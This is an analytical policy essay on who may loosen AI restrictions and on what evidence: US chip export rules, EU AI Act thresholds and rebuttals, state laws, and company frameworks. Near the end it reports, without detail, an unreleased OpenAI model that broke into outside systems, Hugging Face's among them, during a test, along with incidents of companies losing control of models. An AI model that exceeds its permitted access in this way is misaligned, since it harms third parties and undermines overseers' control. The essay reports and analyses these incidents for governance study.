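Beijing's refusal of Nvidia's chips does not show that Chinese chips are as good. In *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026), Georgetown University researcher Jacob Feldgoise says Beijing would rather build demand for its own industry than rely on better hardware from Nvidia. The article also reports signs that every leading Chinese model was trained on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips, possibly in data centres outside China. People would have little reason to do this, or to smuggle $160 million of H100s and H200s, if an equal substitute were on sale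 in China.

BIS also had formal ways to make the case but did not use them. It could have opened a foreign availability assessment, as it did for etching machines in 2014. One of the regulations that the January rule amended already provided for case-by-case review where an unrestricted foreign product "performs the same function". Instead of relying on that clause, BIS added a new one for the H200 next to it. Officials may have thought the old clause too narrow, but it was the obvious one to cite if they believed that Huawei had caught up.

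### Or did Washington trade the limits away?

The Commerce Secretary said that the H20 restriction was lifted as part of a trade for magnets, which is about as strong as evidence of such a trade gets. The magnets mattered to American carmakers, and allowing sales of a weaker chip may have been a sensible concession. Even so, the restriction ended for a reason unrelated to supercomputers.

The reason for allowing H200 sales is less clear. The announcement came five weeks after the truce between Presidents Trump and Xi, but China had shown little appetite for American chips, so access to them would have been an odd concession to offer. Washington's clear gain was a quarter of the revenue, if any sales took place, and Nvidia got a market that Huang had spent years defending. I think a commercial bargain between the government and the company explains the decision better than a diplomatic one,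 though it could have been both.

The availability argument probably did persuade some officials, and it explains why they thought lifting the ban would do little harm. If Bloomberg's report was right, the comparison with Huawei was an assessment of sorts, but it stayed inside the White House, where Congress couldn't examine it and no one could test it against a rival estimate. Chinese supply might show that a ban on the H200 no longer kept much from China's army, but it can't justify lifting the ban only for chips that pass through an American port and are charged a tariff there.

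## The EU AI Act: rebuttals, reassessment requests and threshold updates

US law did not require BIS to publish a view of the military risk before allowing H200 sales. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, specifies who may loosen its main restrictions and what they must show first. These provisions have had little effect so far. The compute threshold is still 10^25 FLOPs, although governments, industry groups and independent experts have asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, to change it.

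### What the threshold does

The EU AI Act requires every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU (a "provider") to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material. Providers of models "with systemic risk" must also test them (including by trying to make them misbehave), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists the main dangers as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights.

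A model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOPs is presumed to have them. The Commission can also add an individual model to the class by decision, whatever its training compute.

This definition changes as the field advances. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains systemic risks as those of the most advanced models "at any given point in time", or of others with an equivalent impact. The Act mostly uses its compute threshold to identify the leading models, not to track a fixed level of capability. A model can therefore leave the class without becoming safer, because other companies have built better ones.

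### Arguing that one model is harmless

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. With the notification, Article 52(2) allows the provider to submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the provider fails to show this, the Commission must reject the arguments and the model remains classified as posing systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*, which incorporates the 2026 amendments.

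This wording puts the burden of proof on the provider and limits what it can argue. A provider might show that its model handles only speech, or that a large training run produced a mediocre model. It could not easily cite hospitals' improved backups, because those are not a characteristic of the model.

A provider's most promising argument is probably that its model is well behind the most advanced ones. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, which such a model lacks. Few providers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOPs could have argued this in 2023, but many could now that the largest known training run has used about 5×10^26.

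Companies plan their training compute months ahead, so the notification can fall due before there is a finished model to test. This makes a rebuttal harder, because the provider has to argue from forecasts and Article 52 gives it no later chance to submit test results. The article also sets no deadline for the Commission's answer and leaves open whether the extra duties apply while the provider waits.

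### Who can ask for a second look

When the Commission designates a model by decision under Article 52(4), it applies criteria set out in an annex. These include the size and quality of the training data, the number of business and other users, and how autonomously the model can work, according to *CHAPTER V*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's edition of the Act's rules on models.

The provider of a designated model can request a reassessment under Article 52(5) once six months have passed since the decision. The request must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since then. A sharp fall in the number of users might qualify, but a mistake in the original decision would not. A provider who thinks the Commission was wrong from the start has to challenge the decision in the EU's General Court, normally within about two months. The Commission must take a reassessment request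 into account but may decline to reassess the model, whereas OFAC must give a petitioner a written decision. If the Commission reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider can make a new request after another six months.

Article 52(5) lets providers request a reassessment, but only for models designated under Article 52(4). This excludes models classified as posing systemic risk because of their training compute. Their providers can formally contest the classification only at notification, when least is known about the model. The class depends on what the most advanced models can do, so the case for removing an older model from it gets stronger every year, but the Act gives the provider no way to make that case. The drafters may have omitted a reassessment right for these models because a company can't undo the computation it has spent.

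Such a provider can still challenge a rejected rebuttal in court. It can also write to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises models, which may reconsider but doesn't have to. It can make a new case when it notifies a new model, but it is not always clear whether an updated version counts as new, because the Commission's July 2025 guidelines give indicative criteria rather than a complete method, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*. Otherwise the provider has to wait for the Commission to raise the threshold.

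| Route | Who can start it | What they must show | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttal, Article 52(2) | A provider above 10^25 FLOPs, with its notification | Specific characteristics mean that the model poses no systemic risk | The model stays in the class |
| Reassessment, Article 52(5) | The provider of a model designated by decision, after six months | New reasons since the decision | The designation stays |
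| New threshold, Article 51(3) | The Commission | The change is needed to reflect the state of the art | The threshold stays at 10^25 |
| Removal of a high-risk use, Article 7(3) | The Commission | No significant risk remains and overall protection does not fall | The use stays on the list |

### Changing the number

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when this is necessary for it to "reflect the state of the art". It would do so by delegated act, a measure the Commission adopts under a power that the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote, have given it in the law itself. Article 97 governs the process:

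1. The Commission consults experts chosen by the member states. It usually also publishes a draft for four weeks of comments.
2. It adopts the act and notifies Parliament and the Council.
3. Either of them can object within three months, and either can extend that period by another three.
4. If neither objects, the act enters into force. This can happen sooner if both say they will not object.

Parliament can object by a majority of all its members (361 of 720), and the Council by a qualified majority. Either can reject the delegated act but not amend it. If the Commission adopted a new threshold in mid-December 2026, it would take effect between mid-March and mid-June 2027, unless both bodies cleared it early.

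This is a stronger check than Congress had over supercomputer exports, because one EU institution can block an increase alone and no president can veto its objection. But in both systems, an increase goes through if the legislators do nothing. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the 2026 amending law, shows that the Commission's power runs for five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically for another five unless Parliament or the Council opposes this. Either can revoke the power at any time.

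Article 51(3) gives two examples of developments that might justify changing the threshold. Algorithmic improvements are a reason to lower it, and more efficient hardware is usually a reason to raise it. The goal of reflecting the state of the art favours raising it, but no single number will reliably identify the most advanced models. DeepSeek's R1, for example, was a strong model well below the present threshold. Article 51(3) also lets the Commission add benchmarks and other indicators, so it could raise the threshold and use tests to identify models like R1.

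### High-risk uses and scheduled reviews

The Act's separate class of high-risk AI systems is defined by use, not training compute. Annex III lists most of those uses, such as ranking job applicants, deciding who gets a loan and assessing asylum claims. Under Article 7(3), the Commission can remove a use from the list by delegated act if it no longer poses any significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and if removing it would not reduce the overall level of protection under EU law.

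The test for removing a use from the high-risk list comes closer to requiring proof of reduced risk than anything in the US chip rules. The condition that removal must not lower overall protection is especially demanding, because ending a duty nearly always takes away some protection unless another law has replaced it. The Commission must also weigh how well existing EU law prevents the harm or compensates for it, so societal adaptation counts, at least when it takes the form of legislation. Adding a use is easier, since the Commission only has to show that the use is at least as risky as one already on the list.

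A company that makes recruitment software may be able to exempt its own product from the high-risk rules, though it can't petition to have recruitment removed from Annex III. Under Article 6(3), a provider can conclude that its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The provider documents its reasoning and registers the system, without needing official approval beforehand. A company with a spreadsheet tool for sorting CVs can therefore avoid the stricter rules more easily than a company with an ageing model trained on 2×10^25 FLOPs.

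Article 112 requires the Commission to assess every year whether Annex III and the list of banned AI practices need amending, and to report its findings to Parliament and the Council. The Commission must also consider by August 2028 whether Annex III needs new areas, and evaluate the whole Act by August 2029. It must then repeat both reviews every four years.

The yearly review doesn't cover the compute threshold, and the first evaluation that must cover it is due in August 2029, nearly six years after lawmakers settled on 10^25. If training efficiency triples every year, a cautious estimate, the compute needed for a given capability will have fallen about 500-fold by then. Before that evaluation, the Commission will review the threshold only if it chooses to.

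### Models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOPs

If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, the figure California uses, all but three of the 33 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list would fall below it. GPT-5, which came out later, would be almost exactly at the threshold.

Providers of the models in between would keep the general duties on documentation, copyright and training summaries. They would no longer have to test for systemic risks, reduce them, report serious incidents or meet the Act's security requirements. Those that publish their weights under an open licence would also be exempt from some of the documentation, because the Act denies that exemption only to models with systemic risk.

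Raising the threshold would also shift the burden of proof. A provider at 5×10^25 FLOPs now has to persuade the Commission that its model should be left out of the class. If the threshold were above that level, the Commission would have to establish that the model belongs in the class, probably with much less information, since the provider would no longer have to send it test results or incident reports. The Commission might therefore take longer to learn that a model is dangerous.

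The Commission could still designate such a model by decision. Under its criteria, a model is presumed to have a high market impact if it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, so a popular model would be a natural candidate. Its provider could then request a reassessment every six months, which it cannot do today. But the Commission would have to investigate each model separately, and an obscure model that is good at hacking could have very few registered users.

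The case for a higher threshold is strong if the Act's purpose is to supervise the few most advanced models. It is weaker if the purpose is to prevent harm, because the damage from an attack on a hospital doesn't depend on how the attacker's model ranks against the newest ones. Article 51(3) doesn't require the Commission to show that the models a higher threshold would exclude are safe before adopting it.

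### Pressure to update the threshold

By December 2024, well before the Act's rules for general-purpose models became enforceable, the Commission's Joint Research Centre was studying how to classify these models. Its work led to recommendations on the threshold.

In July 2025, France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The company most likely to benefit was Mistral, based in Paris, whose largest models are only slightly above 10^25 by outside estimates. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, also supported a revised threshold and a rebuttal mechanism. The Commission planned to brief governments' representatives on the AI Board on 18 September. It preferred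 to keep the subject separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law.

Because of that separation, the package of AI Act amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025 did not change the compute threshold. CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained that the package had missed the chance to raise an "outdated compute threshold", according to Euronews (2025).

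An internal Commission note from early February 2026 ranked the further rules needed to implement the Act. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the priorities. Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026) reports that the postponed items included the criteria for designating models by decision. It was unclear whether the postponed items would wait until 2027. This order is questionable, because the Commission would rely on those criteria to deal with any dangerous model that a higher threshold no longer covered.

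By April the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one and tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the following months. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) described the dispute as a conflict between keeping rules current and keeping them predictable. Predictability was a reasonable concern that spring, because companies were preparing for enforcement in August and an increase in June would have penalised those that had already spent money on compliance.

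France, Germany and the independent experts wanted similar changes for different reasons. France and Germany wanted relief for local companies, which is a legitimate aim of industrial policy but not evidence about risk. The experts were concerned that the 10^25 threshold no longer identifies the models the Act is meant for, which fits the wording of Article 51(3) much better. Their concern would also support less welcome changes, such as adding tests that cover efficient models below the threshold.

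### Since enforcement began

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on models on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). It can now fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their recent safety incidents.

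The threshold has not changed. The 2026 amendments did not change Article 51, and no delegated act has followed. The AI Board's agenda for its 18 November meeting covered industrial AI, AI literacy and market surveillance, among other topics. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) mentions no discussion of the threshold in its account of the meeting.

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission does not appear to have published a list yet, and it has announced no designation by decision. If it has made none, nobody has been able to request a reassessment. No accepted rebuttal has become public, though the Commission could accept one without announcing it. Without a list, outsiders can't tell whether a well-known model is missing because its provider never notified the Commission,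 because a rebuttal succeeded, or because its training compute was too low.

In an open letter described by Uuk, three civil society groups point out a related weakness, which is that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to be able to verify those declarations, including the amount of training compute. Rebuttals have the same weakness, since the company that wants the exemption has most of the evidence.

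#### The Scientific Panel

The Commission can get independent advice on these questions from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 experts, including Bengio, who serve renewable two-year terms. The panel advises on the classification of models and alerts the AI Office to systemic risks, according to the Commission's page on the panel. A "qualified alert" from the panel can lead the Commission to designate a model as posing systemic risk.

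The panel can prompt the Commission to add a model to the class, but Article 52 gives it no part in judging a rebuttal or a reassessment request. The AI Office could still ask for its opinion, and probably should, because the panel has no stake in an exemption and its members were recruited partly for their experience in measuring compute and testing models. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which companies lost control of their models, the difficulty of monitoring models, and self-improving AI. The Commission's page, updated in November, mentions no qualified alert.

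### What the 2026 amendments postponed

The package the Commission proposed in November 2025 became Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply.

| Subject | What changed | Reason in the law |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III | Duties start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 | Late technical standards and national authorities |
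| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Duties start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027 | The same |
| AI in machinery | Most duties move to the machinery law, by August 2028 | Overlap between the two laws |
| Products covered by certain other safety laws | The Commission may limit duties that those laws already match | Duplication |
| AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | Banned from 2 December 2026 | New and widespread abuse |

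The two delays are the most important changes. Lawmakers found that companies would have to comply before the standards explaining how were ready and before some countries had appointed anyone to supervise compliance, not that software for ranking job applicants had become less risky. The duties remain in the law and will start on the new dates without another vote. Removing recruitment from Annex III under Article 7(3) would have required evidence about the risk, and would have ended the duties until the Commission added recruitment again.

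For some products, however, the 16-month delay amounts to a permanent exemption. Under Article 111, the high-risk duties don't apply to a system already on the market when they start, unless its design later changes significantly. The amending law explains that selling one unit before the deadline also exempts later units of the same type. A recruitment tool first sold in November 2027 could therefore remain on sale for years without complying, whereas under the old timetable it would have had to comply from its first day. Many systems will lose the exemption because providers update AI products often, and systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The rest will stay exempt, though nobody had to show that they were safe.

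The provision on products covered by other safety laws is a better model for lifting a duty. The Commission can limit a duty that duplicates one in another law only if the other law gives equal or greater protection and the change doesn't reduce the Act's overall level of protection. It has to adopt the necessary delegated acts by 2 August 2027. The Act sets no deadline for deciding whether the 10^25 threshold is still right.

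The amendments also created a way to reopen some decisions when the facts change. When the AI Office investigates certain systems, such as a chatbot made by the developer of its underlying model, the company can offer commitments that the Office then makes binding. The Office can reopen the case, on its own initiative or on request, if the facts behind its decision have changed materially. A company could use this to argue that a safeguard it promised is no longer needed, though a reopened case could also end in stricter terms.

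Critics on both sides were unhappy with the delay. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, which campaigns for consumers in financial policy, told Euronews that the Commission's plan was to "deregulate to accelerate", and that people could be refused loans by biased models without knowing it. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes were mostly cosmetic, which would mean the EU only gained time.

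Raposo is right that the delay leaves most of the high-risk requirements as they were, but "cosmetic" is too strong, given the changes for machinery and the systems that will escape the rules by reaching the market early. The extra time will be useful if the standards are ready by December 2027. If they are late again, companies can ask for another postponement with the same arguments they used in 2025, and the EU will again have to decide without seeing the rules in operation.

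## US state laws and company safety frameworks: who may change the line

The European Commission can change its compute threshold, subject to a veto. In California and New York, only the legislature can change the state's threshold, though state agencies can advise. But both states let the companies that build the models decide what level of ability counts as dangerous, and a company can change that level without anyone's approval.

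### California's yearly advice

The Department of Technology's yearly advice on Senate Bill 53, first due by 1 January 2027, covers three definitions, including the one that contains the 10^26 threshold. Under the text that AGORA reproduces, "frontier model" should cover models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" companies at that frontier, and "large frontier developer" the well-resourced companies among them. If a federal law defines these terms, the department must follow it as far as the bill's purposes allow.

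None of these aims concerns how dangerous a model is. The legislature knew this, since it acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need a new law. A department that follows its instructions will therefore tend to recommend a higher threshold as training runs grow, even if models just below the line can do more harm than before.

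The process is also slow. If the department recommends a new number on 1 January 2027 and the legislature adopts it that year, the change would normally take effect in January 2028, more than two years after the governor signed the bill. If training efficiency triples every year, a given capability will by then need about a twelfth of the compute it needed at the signing.

Senate Bill 53 followed a study that Governor Gavin Newsom requested in September 2024, the month he vetoed a stricter bill. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) called thresholds imperfect but often necessary. They advised lawmakers to decide what a policy is for before choosing a threshold, and to provide ways to adapt it later, including replacing the measure it uses. The bill partly follows this advice. The department can recommend a measure other than compute, but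 the criteria of predictability and outside checking both favour compute.

The experts' examples suggest that the measure may need replacing. They named eight models as at the frontier in March 2025, including DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. Only one of the eight, xAI's Grok 3, is among the three models that Epoch AI's mid-2025 list places above 10^26 FLOPs.

### New York drops an audit

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a summary of the audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Hochul signed a replacement on 27 March 2026, which uses California's thresholds of 10^26 FLOPs and $500 million in yearly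 revenue (New York State Senate, 2026). It does not require an audit, only that large developers describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks.

New York removed the audit requirement before any company had to comply with it. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the replacement as bringing the Act closer to California's law. That is a reasonable aim, since companies would otherwise have to follow two sets of rules, but it is unrelated to whether audits were still needed. The legislature gave no reason for the change in its published findings.

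A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the Act. From January 2028, it must report every year to the governor and legislative leaders, including any updates it recommends. It can also write rules, including ones that add reporting or publication duties. But the 10^26 figure is in the Act itself, and the rulemaking section doesn't let the office change it. The office can therefore add to a covered company's duties without new legislation, but it cannot remove a company from the Act's coverage.

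State agencies can lift one duty, the requirement that developers report serious safety incidents promptly (within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York). If a federal reporting rule is at least as strict, the state agency may let developers follow that rule instead, but it must withdraw this permission if the federal rule stops being equivalent. This is a well-designed way to lift a restriction because the state duty is lifted only while the federal rule offers equivalent protection.

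Congress could override both laws. Senate Bill 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and Wiley notes that the Trump administration wants one federal AI law instead of separate state ones. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026) identifies the administration's National Policy Framework for AI as the main effort to override state rules. If Congress agreed, the thresholds could disappear without a decision by either state or a finding that the models had become safer.

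### Thresholds that companies write for themselves

California and New York require large developers to set their own capability thresholds and publish them in a safety framework. Both laws define a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. California can fine a developer that breaks its own framework up to $1 million per violation. New York can fine one up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

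A developer that expects to break its framework can change it first. Both laws give it 30 days to publish the modified framework and a justification, so a looser threshold can be in force for a month before outsiders learn of it. The justification must not be materially false or misleading, but no official has to accept it. In May 2026 Senator Andrew Gounardes proposed that New York's office set minimum standards for these frameworks by July 2028. The bill went to a committee, according to the New York State Senate's website. If it passed, an agency could for the first time stop a company from lowering its standards below a set minimum.

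These laws may not cover the best-known company policies. Anthropic says it handles the legal definitions in separate compliance documents. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a *Frontier Governance Framework* for California and the EU, but kept its older *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach. If regulators treat only the compliance documents as the legal framework, a company can loosen its main safety policy without publishing the justification that state law would otherwise require.

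| Line | Who can move it | What they must report | Does a rival's model count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's 10^26 | Legislature and governor | Yearly agency advice from 2027 | Only through where the frontier is |
| New York's 10^26 | Legislature and governor | Yearly agency report from 2028 | Not mentioned |
| Anthropic's safeguards | Chief executive and a responsible scaling officer, or the board and a trust if the case rests on rivals | Risk Reports every three to six months | Yes |
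| OpenAI's safeguards | Company leadership, advised by an internal group | A public acknowledgement if a rival is the reason | Yes, under three conditions |

### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to reduce its own models' risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Its rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, separates what the company plans to do in any case from recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened, so it loosened the promise because of what competitors might do, not because the danger had fallen.

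Anthropic can now lower a safeguard and disclose the change afterwards, generally in its next Risk Report, which the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer approve. It says it should make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk.

The procedure is stricter when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose the same risk. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, must then approve the report. Anthropic must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, and what it has done to warn the public and advocate for regulation.

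Competitors' progress can also release Anthropic from a commitment to wait. Anthropic promises that if it has a model that can automate AI research, and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends once Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead. This works like an automatic trigger, except that Anthropic itself judges whether the condition has been met.

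Much therefore depends on when a model counts as automating AI research. One test is whether AI has doubled the pace of progress. In Anthropic's example, more compute and better methods together produce a ninefold gain in a normal year, so a doubled pace would produce an 81-fold gain. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that it would not consider the threshold crossed if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. Suppose the yearly gain without AI had fallen to threefold and AI raised it back to ninefold. AI would have doubled the pace, but the threshold would not be crossed. Anthropic explains that the threshold is meant to detect progress that feeds on itself and speeds up. That reading is defensible, but it also means a slowdown in chip supply could hide how much of the research AI was doing.

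Anthropic has changed other definitions too. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security standard must withstand, eight days before it first applied that standard to a model. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, not from a few employees stealing the model. This argument about risk is plausible, though the timing suggests the old wording had become inconvenient. In April 2026 Anthropic tightened its policy instead, giving the trust the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers.

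Critics saw the February rewrite as a broken promise. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and now works at Anthropic, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He had wanted the policies to push developers to prepare safeguards in time, and came to think that ambitious public goals would do this better than fixed commitments.

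In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that Anthropic would not keep, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It also noted that the new reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself. An outside review is compulsory only if the trust asks for one, or if a report covers a model that crosses the research threshold and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

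Anthropic's old promise was never as firm as it sounded, because the company could always rewrite its policy. The main loss is that Anthropic now only has to publish an argument to go ahead, whereas before it would have had to break a clear rule in public.

### OpenAI's three conditions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level in either of the first two needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

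OpenAI classifies a model's biological and chemical ability by comparing it with the tools available in 2021. A model that helps a novice to make a known biological weapon therefore stays at High even if every competitor sells one that does the same. The safeguards, however, can change with the market. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI can rigorously confirm this, it may reduce its own on three conditions:

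- it judges that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, company leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The group also considers other companies' deployments when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and the framework does not apply the three conditions to that judgment. A competitor's model could therefore influence a release without public acknowledgement.

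Suppose a company published the weights of a model that could carry out whole cyberattacks on reasonably well-defended networks, a capability that would count as High. Anybody can strip the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, so OpenAI could satisfy the third condition with almost any safeguard. The first condition would then be the main constraint, but OpenAI could easily argue that one more such model adds little risk when attackers already have the first. Several companies could make that argument in turn, each with some justification, and attackers would end up with a wider choice of models and more computing power to run them.

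OpenAI has also narrowed the set of risks it tracks. In April 2025 it dropped persuasion, saying that it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm and needed solutions from society as a whole. It moved nuclear and radiological risks to a category for further research, partly because nobody can study them fully without classified information, which makes the risks hard to measure but does not show that they are small. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the clearer structure but objected that the sections on safeguards committed OpenAI to little, because they did not say how confident it had to be that the safeguards worked.

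On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Another unreleased model had broken into outside systems during a test, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, and called its safety framework out of date. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*.

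OpenAI had said in its framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. Yet on 28 September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* reported that the company was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices. The pause shows that a company can tighten its rules quickly without a law requiring it. It also shows that OpenAI was working out what Critical required after it had a model at that level.

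### Google DeepMind's levels

Google DeepMind applies its strictest measures to models that reach "critical capability levels". In September 2025, it sharpened the definitions of these levels to identify the threats that most need those measures (Google DeepMind, 2025). In April 2026, it added "tracked capability levels" in some areas. Sharper definitions can loosen a restriction without changing any safeguard, because a model that no longer meets the definition no longer needs the strictest measures.

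An earlier version of the framework, from February 2025, required an internal governance body to approve the safety case for a model at a critical level before general release. Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, since some measures do little good if only one company takes them. The framework did not set conditions like OpenAI's for taking competitors' behaviour into account.

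### From Mythos to Fable in two months

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. The organisations were to use it to secure their own software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use.

The model's ability had not become less dangerous. Anthropic released Fable 5 alongside Claude Mythos 5, the version for approved organisations. It would probably not have kept Mythos 5 restricted if it had decided that the April warning was exaggerated. There was some evidence that the warning was exaggerated. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published in June 2026, Epoch AI found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical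 gain in finding them.

Society had not had time to adapt either. Project Glasswing was meant to let defenders repair their software first, but repairs were slow. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's public ledger of AI-found flaws listed 217 as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers. Defenders can't have fixed many of these flaws during two months in the spring.

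Competitors probably hadn't caught up either. If the model was seven months ahead of the trend in April, a typical rival would have matched it in about November. Commercial pressure may still have influenced the date, since a company earns little from a lead if it can't sell the model.

The safeguards had clearly changed. Fable 5 sent some requests to a weaker model, so Anthropic had in effect replaced a limit on who could use the model with a limit on what most people could use it for. That is a sound reason to relax a restriction, provided the safeguards hold up against people trying to defeat them.

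Anthropic's policy had little bearing on the decision. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research, but not hacking by users. A comparison of hacking ability alone would therefore not have triggered the policy's requirement for board and trust approval when a case rests on competitors. California's law did require Anthropic to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments with the new model, but it counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. That excludes attacks in which a criminal directs the model step by step.

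Anthropic can still tighten Fable's safeguards or withdraw the model within hours, because Fable runs on computers that the company and its cloud partners control. However, Anthropic can't undo an attack that has already happened.

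## Proposals for updating AI thresholds and ending pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic can rewrite their own thresholds whenever their leaders agree, but a government that puts a numerical threshold into law needs a procedure for changing it. Some researchers have proposed adjusting the threshold to track the largest training runs or gains in efficiency. Others have proposed relying less on it by testing models or regulating whole companies. Campaigners and politicians have also proposed pauses and bans on advanced AI, but their proposals usually give more detail on how to start them than on how to end them.

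### The Joint Research Centre study

The most detailed plan for a compute threshold is in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Erben, Negele, Heim and Sevilla recommended raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOPs. They thought the existing threshold already covered models too dated to pose a systemic risk, and that officials could examine only a limited number of models thoroughly. They recommended that the threshold cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

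Twice a year, the enforcing authority would consult technical experts and consider how many models the threshold covered, how much recent models had improved, and how much efficiency had increased. Training runs had been growing four- to fivefold a year, so a threshold meant to last six months would have to allow for them to double in size.

The four researchers would have the regulator lower the compute threshold only as a last resort, after trying its other powers. They expected smaller developers to reach today's most advanced capabilities with less compute, but a threshold low enough to cover them would also cover many old models. In the EU, the main other power is to designate a model by decision, but the criteria for that are among the items the Commission has postponed.

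The proposed threshold of 10^26 did not quite fit its aim. On Epoch AI's projections, it would have covered the intended number of models for most of 2026 but would be too low by the following January. Such forecasts are also very uncertain. The study's own estimates of how many models would pass 10^25 between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007, which is too wide a range to be much help to an authority deciding how many testers to hire.

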